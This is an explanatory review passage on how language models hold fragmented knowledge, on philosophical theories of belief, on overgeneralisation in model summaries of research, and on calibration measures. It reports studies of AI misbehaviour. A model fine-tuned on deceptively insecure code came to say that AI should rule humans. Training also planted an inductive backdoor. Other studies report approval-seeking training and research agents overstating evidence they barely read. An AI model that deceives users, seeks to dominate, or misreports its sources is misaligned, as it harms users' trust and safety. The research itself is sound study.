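Howe and Wingate then showed that the networks could share knowledge between copies of the vocabulary. They gave each word, such as "apple", the same starting values in every copy, but let those values drift apart during training. The model learned as efficiently as one with a single vocabulary. In another experiment, they trained a model with one vocabulary and duplicated its word tokens afterwards. After a short period of further training, it could handle up to eight copies with no lasting loss. Both experiments show that some settings of the weights serve every copy at once, although ordinary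 training from a random starting point did not find them.

Showing the models how the copies corresponded helped surprisingly little. The researchers added passages that appeared first in one copy and then in another, like a text with its translation. The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly, but with most numbers of copies they still learned the rest of the material separately for each copy. With eight copies, the translations did eventually help, though at about one billion parameters they did so only when they made up half of the training data. Training the network directly to represent matching passages in similar ways removed more than 80 per cent of the performance loss with six or eight copies, but none of it with two. Howe and Wingate have no explanation for this difference.

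Real languages offer many more clues than these copies do, including shared names, numbers and similar spellings, but small models made limited use of them. When the researchers trained models of up to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, the models did only slightly better with a shared vocabulary than with two completely separate ones.

Different formats in the same language could even interfere with each other. A 35-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 15,000 invented people recalled 83.8 per cent of the facts in biographical form. When the training data also included the same facts as questions and answers, this fell to 18.8 per cent, although the model answered the questions almost perfectly. Giving each format its own vocabulary raised the figure for biographies to 51.5 per cent. The model was too small to store both versions well, and a shared vocabulary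 made the interference worse.

These experiments used small models that read only short stretches of text, and most of the results come from a single training run. Large models clearly share more knowledge across forms than these did, since GPT-4o carried nearly two-thirds of its single-language facts into other languages. But next-token prediction doesn't directly reward a model for storing a fact only once. If separate entries let the model predict each kind of text well enough, further training on the same kinds of text may strengthen them without joining them.

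## Whether fragmented knowledge counts as belief

Suppose a model can say where Oasis played their first gig but, given the name of the club, cannot say which band played its first gig there. It is unclear whether the model believes the fact, since a model that does ought to answer both questions and one that doesn't ought to answer neither. Philosophers found the same problem in people long before language models existed, and several concluded that a person's beliefs do not form a single unified set.

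In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis used himself as an example of fragmented belief. He had once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He believed each of these claims, which cannot all be true, but he did not believe the single claim that combines them. He said this was because his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations and never all came into play at once. The belief about the street was in one fragment, the belief about the railway in another, and the belief that they were parallel in both, so each fragment was consistent. Once he put the fragments together, he decided that both the street and the railway ran north-east to south-west.

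Under Lewis's rule, a person believes whatever at least one fragment contains. Someone can therefore believe A and believe B without believing "A and B". Lewis accepted that a stricter rule, which counts only what every fragment contains, is also legitimate.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan argues that a single body of beliefs containing contradictions would not describe Lewis's behaviour. Someone with Lewis's three beliefs follows one sensible map on the street and a different sensible map on the train, rather than walking around Princeton as if its geometry were impossible. Nor is it enough to say which map a person uses at which time, because people can draw on different beliefs for two activities at once. Egan takes an example from Robert Stalnaker, another early defender of fragmentation, of a chess player who plays expertly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice.

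### Having information and being able to use it

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, distinguish having information from being able to use it. Their example is the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt". The answer is "dreamt". Anyone who knows how to spell the word already has all the information needed, and would agree at once if told that it ends in "mt", yet most people have to search for the answer. Elga and Rayo explain that solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose. They doubt that the solver learns anything new, though they acknowledge that some philosophers would disagree.

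Elga and Rayo's other main example is close to a human reversal curse. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. He can give her apartment number when he hears her name, but he can't give her name when asked who lives in 23-H. Elga and Rayo describe people like Jack with an access table, which lists the information a person can use in each circumstance. The table below does this for both examples.

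| Question | Information the person can use |
|---|---|
| Is "dreamt" an English word ending in "mt"? | That it is |
| Which English word ends in "mt"? | Nothing relevant |
| Which apartment does Beatrice Ogden live in? | That she lives in 23-H |
| Who lives in 23-H? | Nothing relevant |

Elga and Rayo would say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H if his table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily expect from someone with that belief. They reject the simpler rule that he believes whatever appears in any row. Their approach leaves borderline cases, but the table still fully describes what Jack can and cannot do.

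### Do fragments explain anything?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragments correspond to nothing in human psychology. Whether a memory comes to mind depends on cues, and a cue can bring up one memory without another that the brain stores in the same system. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but not about spiders, although one memory system handles both. If that person's beliefs about the two animals conflict, she will behave much as Lewis did. The boundaries between fragments would then not match the divisions that psychologists have found.

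Norby also argues that the theory is circular. According to the theory, if you believe p, you will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But its only account of what makes a fragment active is that the fragment is guiding what you do. So the theory amounts only to the claim that you will act as if p is true when you are disposed to act as if p is true. Psychologists could fill the gap by discovering when people use particular beliefs, but Norby replies that these discoveries would then provide the whole explanation.

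On a more modest version, someone who believes p will act as if p is true in some circumstances. Norby points out that this is also true of people who don't believe p. If you say that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, even though I know the tooth isn't gold.

Elga and Rayo answer the charge of triviality by keeping the rows of the table broad. A table with a separate row for every question would only list what a person does. A row for reverse questions in general is more useful because it predicts failures on facts that nobody has tested yet. The WikiProfile results provide some support for such a row in language models, though the models still answered most reverse questions about stored facts correctly. Egan, who sides with Elga and Rayo, still considers how finely to divide the rows an open and urgent problem.

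Elhelo and colleagues switched off small groups of components inside language models, and their results answer part of the objection for the models they tested. A researcher can identify the components behind a fact in one task, disable them, and predict which kind of question the model will now get wrong. "Active" then means something other than "guiding the answer", so the explanation is no longer circular.

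However, these components are a poor match for Lewis's fragments, which were whole bodies of belief from which he could reason, such as a map of Princeton. Disabling the components for one fact left other facts in the same task almost unaffected, so the experiments found something much smaller. They also don't resolve the gold tooth example. A model also needs components to play a character or go along with a user's false assumption, so finding them would not show that the model believes what it writes.

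### The argument from incoherence

Some people would draw a more drastic conclusion, that a model with fragmented knowledge has no beliefs at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system has beliefs only if those beliefs form a largely coherent whole.
2. A model's answers reveal whatever beliefs it has.
3. A model's answers are not largely coherent.
4. Therefore, the model has no beliefs.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) traces the first premise to Donald Davidson and Lewis. Lewis could hold it alongside his theory of fragments because each fragment is coherent. But if coherence within a fragment is enough to satisfy the first premise, the third premise has to be the stronger claim that the model's answers conflict even when the questions are asked in the same way. A failure to reverse a fact does not show that. Egan adds that fragmentation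 can be more rational for someone who forms some beliefs unreliably, since it keeps the bad beliefs from affecting the others.

The second premise is doubtful as well. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability that the task is supposed to measure. Many of the failures in the experiments on fragmentation are also gaps in recall, and a gap is not a contradiction. A model that cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has not denied that he is Tom Cruise. (If it confidently names someone else, that is different.)

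The third premise depends on the model, since GPT-4o contradicted itself far more often than o3-mini in the self-checking test of Mancoridis and colleagues.

### When a model ought to be coherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether any standard of coherence applies to a model. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because the standard does not apply to it. Incoherent answers alone do not show whether a model is irrational or arational.

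Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on its training. Beliefs are supposed to be true, so a belief is defective if it is false. A raw model's internal states are supposed to predict text, and since the text contains plenty of contradictions, a raw model that reproduces them is working properly. They therefore conclude that raw models generally have no beliefs, and that more consistent answers would not change this. However, post-training can reward truthfulness, which they argue can give a model's internal states the aim of being true. Such a model can have beliefs, and those beliefs ought to be consistent. If they conflict, the model is irrational, but it still has them.

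Whether a model's fragmented knowledge counts as belief depends heavily on what post-training rewards. Hofweber and colleagues accept that human raters reward what they think is true, which may not be true. Herrmann and Levinstein more bluntly describe this training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If the training really targets approval, the case that models have beliefs is much weaker.

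Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Ask "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, and do the same for no. The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then:

cr(p) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose a model, asked whether p is true, gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to evasive replies. Its credence in p is then 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If its credence in "not p" is 0.5, the two add up to 1.25, when they should add up to 1.

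A model that aims at the truth has a reason to fix this. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Credences in p and "not p" | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.813 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.781 |

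The coherent pair in the second row is more accurate whether or not p is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

The measure is weak for fragmented knowledge because it uses a yes-or-no question. Someone stuck on the "mt" puzzle would still say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". The formula would give that person a high credence in a fact they could not produce, so it describes only one row of the access table.

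It is also hard to tell whether an incoherent model is irrational or simply reproducing its training data. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose consistency researchers can control. In a follow-up study, some of the same researchers found that a model's probabilities tracked how incoherent its data was. They take this as a sign that rational norms have an effect, but I don't think this is strong evidence, because a model that merely copied its data would produce the same pattern.

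The case for coherence also assumes that the truth is coherent. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that it may not be in normative domains, which concern what people ought to do or value. If he is right, coherence is not a reliable guide to truth in those domains, and making a model's ethical views more coherent could make them worse. His argument does not extend to contradictions about simple facts, such as whether Paris is in France.

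### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein think that a model's answers are not enough to decide what it believes, and propose looking at its internal activity. Researchers do this with a probe, a small separate program trained to read some property from that activity, such as whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria for counting what a probe finds as a belief, and a model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

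| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | One set of probes scored over 80 per cent on common facts, but 40 to 60 per cent after the researchers added negated sentences |
| Coherence | Rewording a sentence leaves the reading unchanged, and negating it reverses the reading | Two probing methods failed on negated sentences |
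| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across different subjects | The pattern for truth differed even between positive and negative sentences about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it produces text | Researchers can alter the representation and see whether answers get worse, but have no comprehensive test |

No single criterion is enough to establish belief. A probe that had learned to detect "most Westerners believe this" could be coherent and accurate on well-known facts without detecting what the model itself believes.

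Fragmentation is mainly a problem for uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single internal representation of belief. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that makes the representation useful to researchers, and they expect better tools to make it easier to meet. I think they are right to treat it as pragmatic. A model that stores its knowledge in pieces is harder to interpret, but that is a weak reason to deny that it believes anything.

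Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about whether models have beliefs at all. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs also require.

### What it means to know that one does not know

Philosophers have two principles about self-knowledge. Writing Kp for "one knows that p", they are:

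- Positive introspection: if Kp, then KKp. If one knows something, one knows that one knows it.
- Negative introspection: if not Kp, then K(not Kp). If one does not know something, one knows that one does not.

Negative introspection fails whenever someone is confidently wrong, as a model is when it hallucinates. A man who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not know this, because it is false, and he is unaware that he does not know it.

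Positive introspection seems to fail for the person stuck on the "mt" puzzle, who knows that "dreamt" ends in "mt" but would deny knowing any such word. Elga and Rayo remark that, on a fragmented account, we need not treat divided minds as exceptions to this principle. We can say that the person knows the fact and knows that they know it when someone mentions "dreamt", but knows neither when searching for a word.

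The same move complicates the sentence "the model knows that it does not know p". Let p be the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, and suppose that a model always names the club when asked about the band, but never names the band when asked about the club. If the second "know" refers to the question about the band, the model does know p. Only truths can be known, so the sentence is then false, whatever the model reports about itself. If the second "know" refers to the question about the club, the model does not know p, and the sentence is true provided that the model recognises this.

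Lewis's two rules don't settle the matter, because they lead to opposite conclusions. The model knows p, and the sentence is false, if knowing p in one fragment is enough, but if every fragment must contain p, the model does not know p and the sentence may be true. Li and colleagues' parametric and outward boundaries differ in much the same way, since the first requires success on at least one question and the second on every question tested.

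Whether the model recognises its ignorance can also depend on how someone asks. It might reply "I don't know" when asked to name the band, but say yes when asked whether it could name the band. A complete claim therefore has to specify two circumstances, the one in which the model lacks the fact (c) and the one in which it recognises the lack (d):

K_d(not K_c p)

When Jack cannot name the person in 23-H, he mutters "I know this, don't tell me", which describes his position better than "I don't know". A model that replies "I don't know" when asked who first played at the Boardwalk may be right about that question. But a developer would be wrong to conclude that the fact is missing from the model's weights, and could find this out by asking it where Oasis first played.

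## Overgeneralisation, or conclusions that reach further than the evidence

All learning goes beyond its evidence. A child who burns her hand on one stove avoids other stoves too, and a model that never generalised could only repeat its training text. A generalisation goes too far when it covers cases where it fails more often than its wording implies.

Suppose a trial finds that a new drug lowers blood pressure in 80 per cent of adults under 65. Nobody older took part. A model could report this in several ways:

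| Report | Whom it covers | How often it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug lowered blood pressure in 80 per cent of participants" | The people in the trial | 20 per cent of the time |
| "The drug usually works in adults under 65" | All adults under 65 | Less than half the time |
| "The drug works" | Apparently everyone | The wording leaves this open |
| "The drug works for everyone" | Everyone | Never |

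Now suppose the drug works in 80 per cent of younger patients but only 40 per cent of those over 65, who make up a third of all patients. It then works for about 67 per cent of patients overall (⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 40), so "the drug usually works" is true on average. But it is a bad guide for a 75-year-old, because the drug fails in 60 per cent of patients over 65. Anyone checking a general claim therefore has to check each group it covers separately.

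In practice, nobody knows how often the drug fails in older people until someone tests it on them, and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true. Researchers usually compare a model's claim with its source instead, and call it overgeneral if it is broader than the source. This is easier to measure, but the source's own claim may be too broad. How strong a claim should be also depends on the subject. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which used a language model to rate the claims in journal articles, reports that they were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. This may be because firm conclusions are harder to reach about people than about mathematics.

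### Summaries of research

The best-known study of this failure is *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals.

Two members of the research team read each text and marked its conclusions as generalised if they contained at least one of three things. One was a generic, a statement about a whole category that does not say how many members it applies to ("the drug lowers blood pressure"). Another was a result in the present tense ("lowers" instead of "lowered"), which suggests a lasting fact rather than a finding about a sample. The last was a recommendation ("doctors should prescribe the drug"). A third reader,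 who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. The problem was clearest in medicine, where only 20 of the 100 original abstracts had such a conclusion. In the other journals, 88 of 100 already did, which left little room for an increase. The table shows how many summaries of the medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion.

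| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The right-hand column shows results for models that had been told not to introduce any inaccuracies. This instruction nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler explanation is that the instruction may have produced longer summaries. A single generalisation is enough for a summary to be classified as generalised, so longer summaries have more chances to be counted, and the analysis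 did not adjust for length.

The Claude models were the exception, since none differed significantly from the original abstracts. This seems right for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the latter also improved when asked for accuracy. The case is much weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalised summaries. ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers count among the models that overgeneralise, produced 41. The two results fell on either side of the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and neither would pass the stricter cut-off the researchers set for this analysis.

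For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. This comparison did not include any Claude models. Experts writing for other experts are also a demanding standard, and other human writers, such as press officers, might have generalised more.

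Some changes were harmless. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, but kept the restriction to adults with obesity. Others could affect treatment. One abstract reported that two specific doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo. The coding scheme counts both changes equally, so its totals measure how often models broadened a claim but not how much harm this could do.

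### Whether newer models do better

These models are now old. Later studies have used different measures, so none is an exact replication, but most reach similar conclusions.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how certain claims sounded instead of how broad they were. Models rewrote single sentences, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. When rewriting scientific findings as newspaper reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 made 50 per cent of them more certain and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 made 32 per cent more certain, so the Claude models were no exception on this measure. GPT-5.4 made only 15 per cent more certain and about twice as many less certain. People making the same judgements often disagreed with one another, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

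Repeated paraphrasing could strengthen more claims. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 per cent of sentences from radiology reports more certain after one paraphrase, and 40 per cent after five. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful link.

The two studies' findings conflict on a popular remedy, lowering the temperature, which is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased distortion in every model they tested, mostly by making claims more certain. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so a low temperature is not a safe general fix.

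Research agents, which search for documents and write long reports on them, have more chances to overstate. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that some of the cited evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. To measure it, they extract a report's main conclusions. One agent searches the cited documents for support, and another searches for qualifications and counter-evidence. A model then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

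The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Between 25 and 27 per cent of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored that high, depending on the set of questions, compared with 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. This method comes closer to measuring whether a claim is warranted than comparing it with a single abstract does. However, an agent told to look for qualifications will usually find some, so the differences between systems are probably more informative than the absolute rates. Careless reading seems to be part of the cause, since another of the systems, GPT Luna 5.6, opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited.

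The results were much better when models had to answer from a few authoritative texts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, gave them sections of clinical guidelines, and told them to back each claim with an exact quotation. Each model extended a recommendation to too wide a population in only 3 to 12 claims, at most about 4 per cent of those with a valid quotation. The judge gave each faulty claim a single label, by far the most common being "unsupported addition", so some claims with that label may also have overgeneralised. The questions were also easy in one respect, because the guidelines contained the answers.

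### Advice from weak evidence

Because chance decides who receives the drug in a randomised trial, the trial can show that the drug causes an improvement. If doctors notice that patients who take the drug do better, the reason might be that healthier patients are more likely to take it. Recommending the drug on this basis turns an observation about past patients into a claim about what would happen if more people took it.

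In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Okumura tested whether models point out this gap. Okumura gave four leading models six sets of statistics about companies adopting AI, none of which could establish a cause. In one, firms that used AI had cut their labour costs by an average of 15 per cent, but these firms might also have differed from other firms in size and industry. The models received the same statistics with two kinds of request, an academic one to examine the data and a practical one for advice that a manager could use. A response counted as cautious if it named at least one specific problem, such as another possible cause.

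| Model | Cautious, academic request | Cautious, practical request | Cautious after a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The reminder in the last column was one sentence asking the model to reconsider its advice in terms of causal relationships. It didn't mention any specific problem, so the models must have been able to identify the problems themselves.

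Almost all the caution under the practical request came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five, users asked for help with a plan or with explaining one, and only one of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and only one scenario was of the open kind.

The main comparison is also flawed because the academic request told the models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships", which is close to asking for the caution that the study measured. The results therefore show that models can explain the problem when asked about causes but rarely mention it when asked for a plan, not that an academic setting makes them careful. The prompts were all in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored every response, including its own.

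### Generic statements and their exceptions

"Birds fly" is true even though penguins do not. *Know your exceptions* (2024) describes generics as generalisations that allow exceptions and do not specify how many cases fit. That number varies widely across the examples in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). "Squares have four sides" has no exceptions, "ducks lay eggs" is true only of some females, and people accept "pit bulls attack children" based on a few attacks.

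A sentence like "birds fly" doesn't specify how many birds fly, so the reader has to infer it. A model that takes it to mean "all birds fly" will conclude that penguins fly. A model that takes "the drug works" to mean "the drug works for everyone" will recommend it to an 80-year-old, even if the drug was tested only on younger adults. Overgeneralisation can therefore happen both when a summary leaves out the limits of a finding and when someone reads that summary too broadly.

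Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how people and models read generic claims. They took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each as a generic ("statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might". They asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how widely each finding applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Laypeople read the generics more broadly than most scientists did, and the models read them more broadly still, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. These ratings do not show what a model would tell a particular patient, but a model that reads "statins reduce the risk" so broadly may not avoid the phrase in its own writing.

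Models can also be inconsistent about whether a generic is true. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tested generics that a model had accepted, such as "birds fly", by asking again after stating either an exception ("penguins don't fly") or a control, which was a supporting example ("owls fly") or an irrelevant fact ("hoes can be used to cut grass"). The models sometimes withdrew their agreement even after the controls, so withdrawing it after an exception is weak evidence that a model has understood the exception. The paper tested seven open models from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

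### Common facts that displace rarer ones

Suppose thousands of web pages give the standard dose of a drug, and a few give a lower dose for people with kidney disease. A user asks for the dose for a patient with kidney disease, and the model gives the standard one. The words "kidney disease" should have changed the answer, but they had little effect because the rest of the question so closely resembled the common case. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) partly attributes it to imbalances in the training data.

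In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), researchers studied the effect with controlled training data, since nobody can count all the ways in which ordinary text expresses a fact. They used pairs of statements that shared most of their words but had different endings, and made one of each pair more common. When asked about the rarer one, models often gave the ending that belonged to the common one. If R is the rate of these errors and P is how many times more common the dominant statement is, then:

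R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

The researchers fitted the constants α and P_c to the data. Each doubling of P adds the same amount, α log 2, to the error rate. The formula can only hold over a limited range, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. The researchers found the same kind of relationship for model size, and for the length of the shared wording relative to the words that set the rare case apart. The result for model size matters because larger models also store more facts, as the Gemma 3 family did. A larger model may be more likely to have stored the kidney dose and still give the standard dose instead.

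### Narrow training with wide effects

Training can also spread a behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

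The control experiments help to explain the spread. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security lesson. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and it also mattered whether the examples suggested that the assistant was deceiving someone.

One likely mechanism is that training favours any change to the weights that makes the examples more probable. A change that affects only code and one that makes the assistant generally malicious would both do this, and nothing in the examples rules out the broader change. Similarly, the drug trial's results from adults under 65 fit "it works in adults under 65" and "it works in everyone" equally well.

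In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century, and named the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. The bird names were good evidence of a period, but the training gave no reason to apply that period to questions about technology.

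### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that a common type of classifier, built from components called ReLUs, becomes more confident as its inputs move away from familiar cases. A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every output score is a linear function of the input.

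Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line can cross only finitely many boundaries, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for class k is:

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

Here v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. Unless two classes have the same slope along the line, the gap between their scores grows in proportion to α. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on these gaps. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73 per cent, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3 per cent. As α grows, the probability approaches 100 per cent, even though the input looks less and less like the training data.

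The proof does not carry over to language models. Their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed list, so nobody can make a word a thousand times larger. Most language models also rescale their internal activity before computing the final scores, which limits how far apart the scores can be. That limit may still allow a probability very close to 100 per cent, so only experiments can show whether language models are safe from this failure. The small model of Zucchet and colleagues was less confident about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones, which is the opposite of the pattern in the theorem.

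### Both failures on one subject

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) reviews more than 250 studies and concludes that many weaknesses of language models are over- or under-generalisations of patterns in text. A single model can show both on the same subject. When asked about causes, the models in Okumura's study could explain why the statistics did not establish one, but they did not use that knowledge when asked for a plan, which is fragmentation. Their advice then treated a correlation as a good enough reason to act, which is overgeneralisation. The fragmentation led to the overgeneralisation, and the reminder reduced both. Knowledge overshadowing can work the same way when a model has stored the exception but does not retrieve it.

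Other ways of reducing fragmentation could make overgeneralisation worse, because sharing knowledge more widely also spreads mistakes, as Egan's defence of fragmentation implies. Howe and Wingate found interference between formats, and Kaplan and colleagues found that invented cities harmed a model's knowledge of real ones. Both findings hint at this risk.

Prompts can also change how often models overstate or understate findings. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to be accurate, the number of abstracts whose conclusions it broadened rose from 23 to 33 out of 200, while the number it narrowed fell from 9 to 2. Both errors became less common, however, when Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. In paraphrases of scientific findings, the share that became more certain fell from 27 to 19 per cent, and the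 share that became less certain from 24 to 21 per cent. These studies measured overstatement and understatement, which is not quite the same as measuring fragmentation.

A model could learn to apply the trial's result when someone asks about the drug in French, but not when someone asks about an 80-year-old. If training could only change how readily the model applies what it has learned, a trade-off would be unavoidable. Making the model more likely to apply the result would help with the question in French and do harm with the one about the 80-year-old, and making it less likely would have the opposite effects. Similarly, training a model to refuse unanswerable questions can lead it to refuse answerable ones. The insecure-code experiments suggest that training examples can teach a model such limits, since the same code had much narrower effects when the user had a legitimate reason to ask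 for it. For the drug, the examples would need to include the trial's result in many wordings and languages, along with questions about older patients, answered by saying that the trial did not include them.

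## Whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right

A model that has learned a drug trial's results only for adults under 65 can still help an 80-year-old if it marks its answer as uncertain, so that the patient knows to ask a doctor. This works only if the model's confidence is accurate, which researchers check by comparing its confidence across many answers with the share that are right.

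### Calibration and discrimination

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers it gives at 80 per cent confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the departures from this into one number. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

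ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers.

The Brier score, which appeared earlier in the case for coherent credences, can also grade a set of answers. It needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and aᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

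The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 50 with 90 per cent confidence and gets 40 right, and answers the other 50 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 30 right. Its confidence is ten points too high in the first group and exactly right in the second, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Its Brier score is (40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.205. Another model also gets 70 questions right but gives 70 per cent confidence every time, so its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21.

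| Measure | Says 90% or 60% | Always says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

A model that always reports 70 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no help in spotting errors, as with the model in Yona and colleagues' example. It could achieve this using only its average accuracy, with no information about any particular question, so good calibration alone does not show boundary awareness.

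The Brier score slightly favours the other model because it reflects discrimination as well as calibration. It splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is Σ (n_b / N)(confidence_b − accuracy_b)². Despite its name, it grows as calibration gets worse.
- Resolution is Σ (n_b / N)(accuracy_b − overall accuracy)². It grows when answers at different confidence levels really do differ in accuracy.
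- Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence at all.

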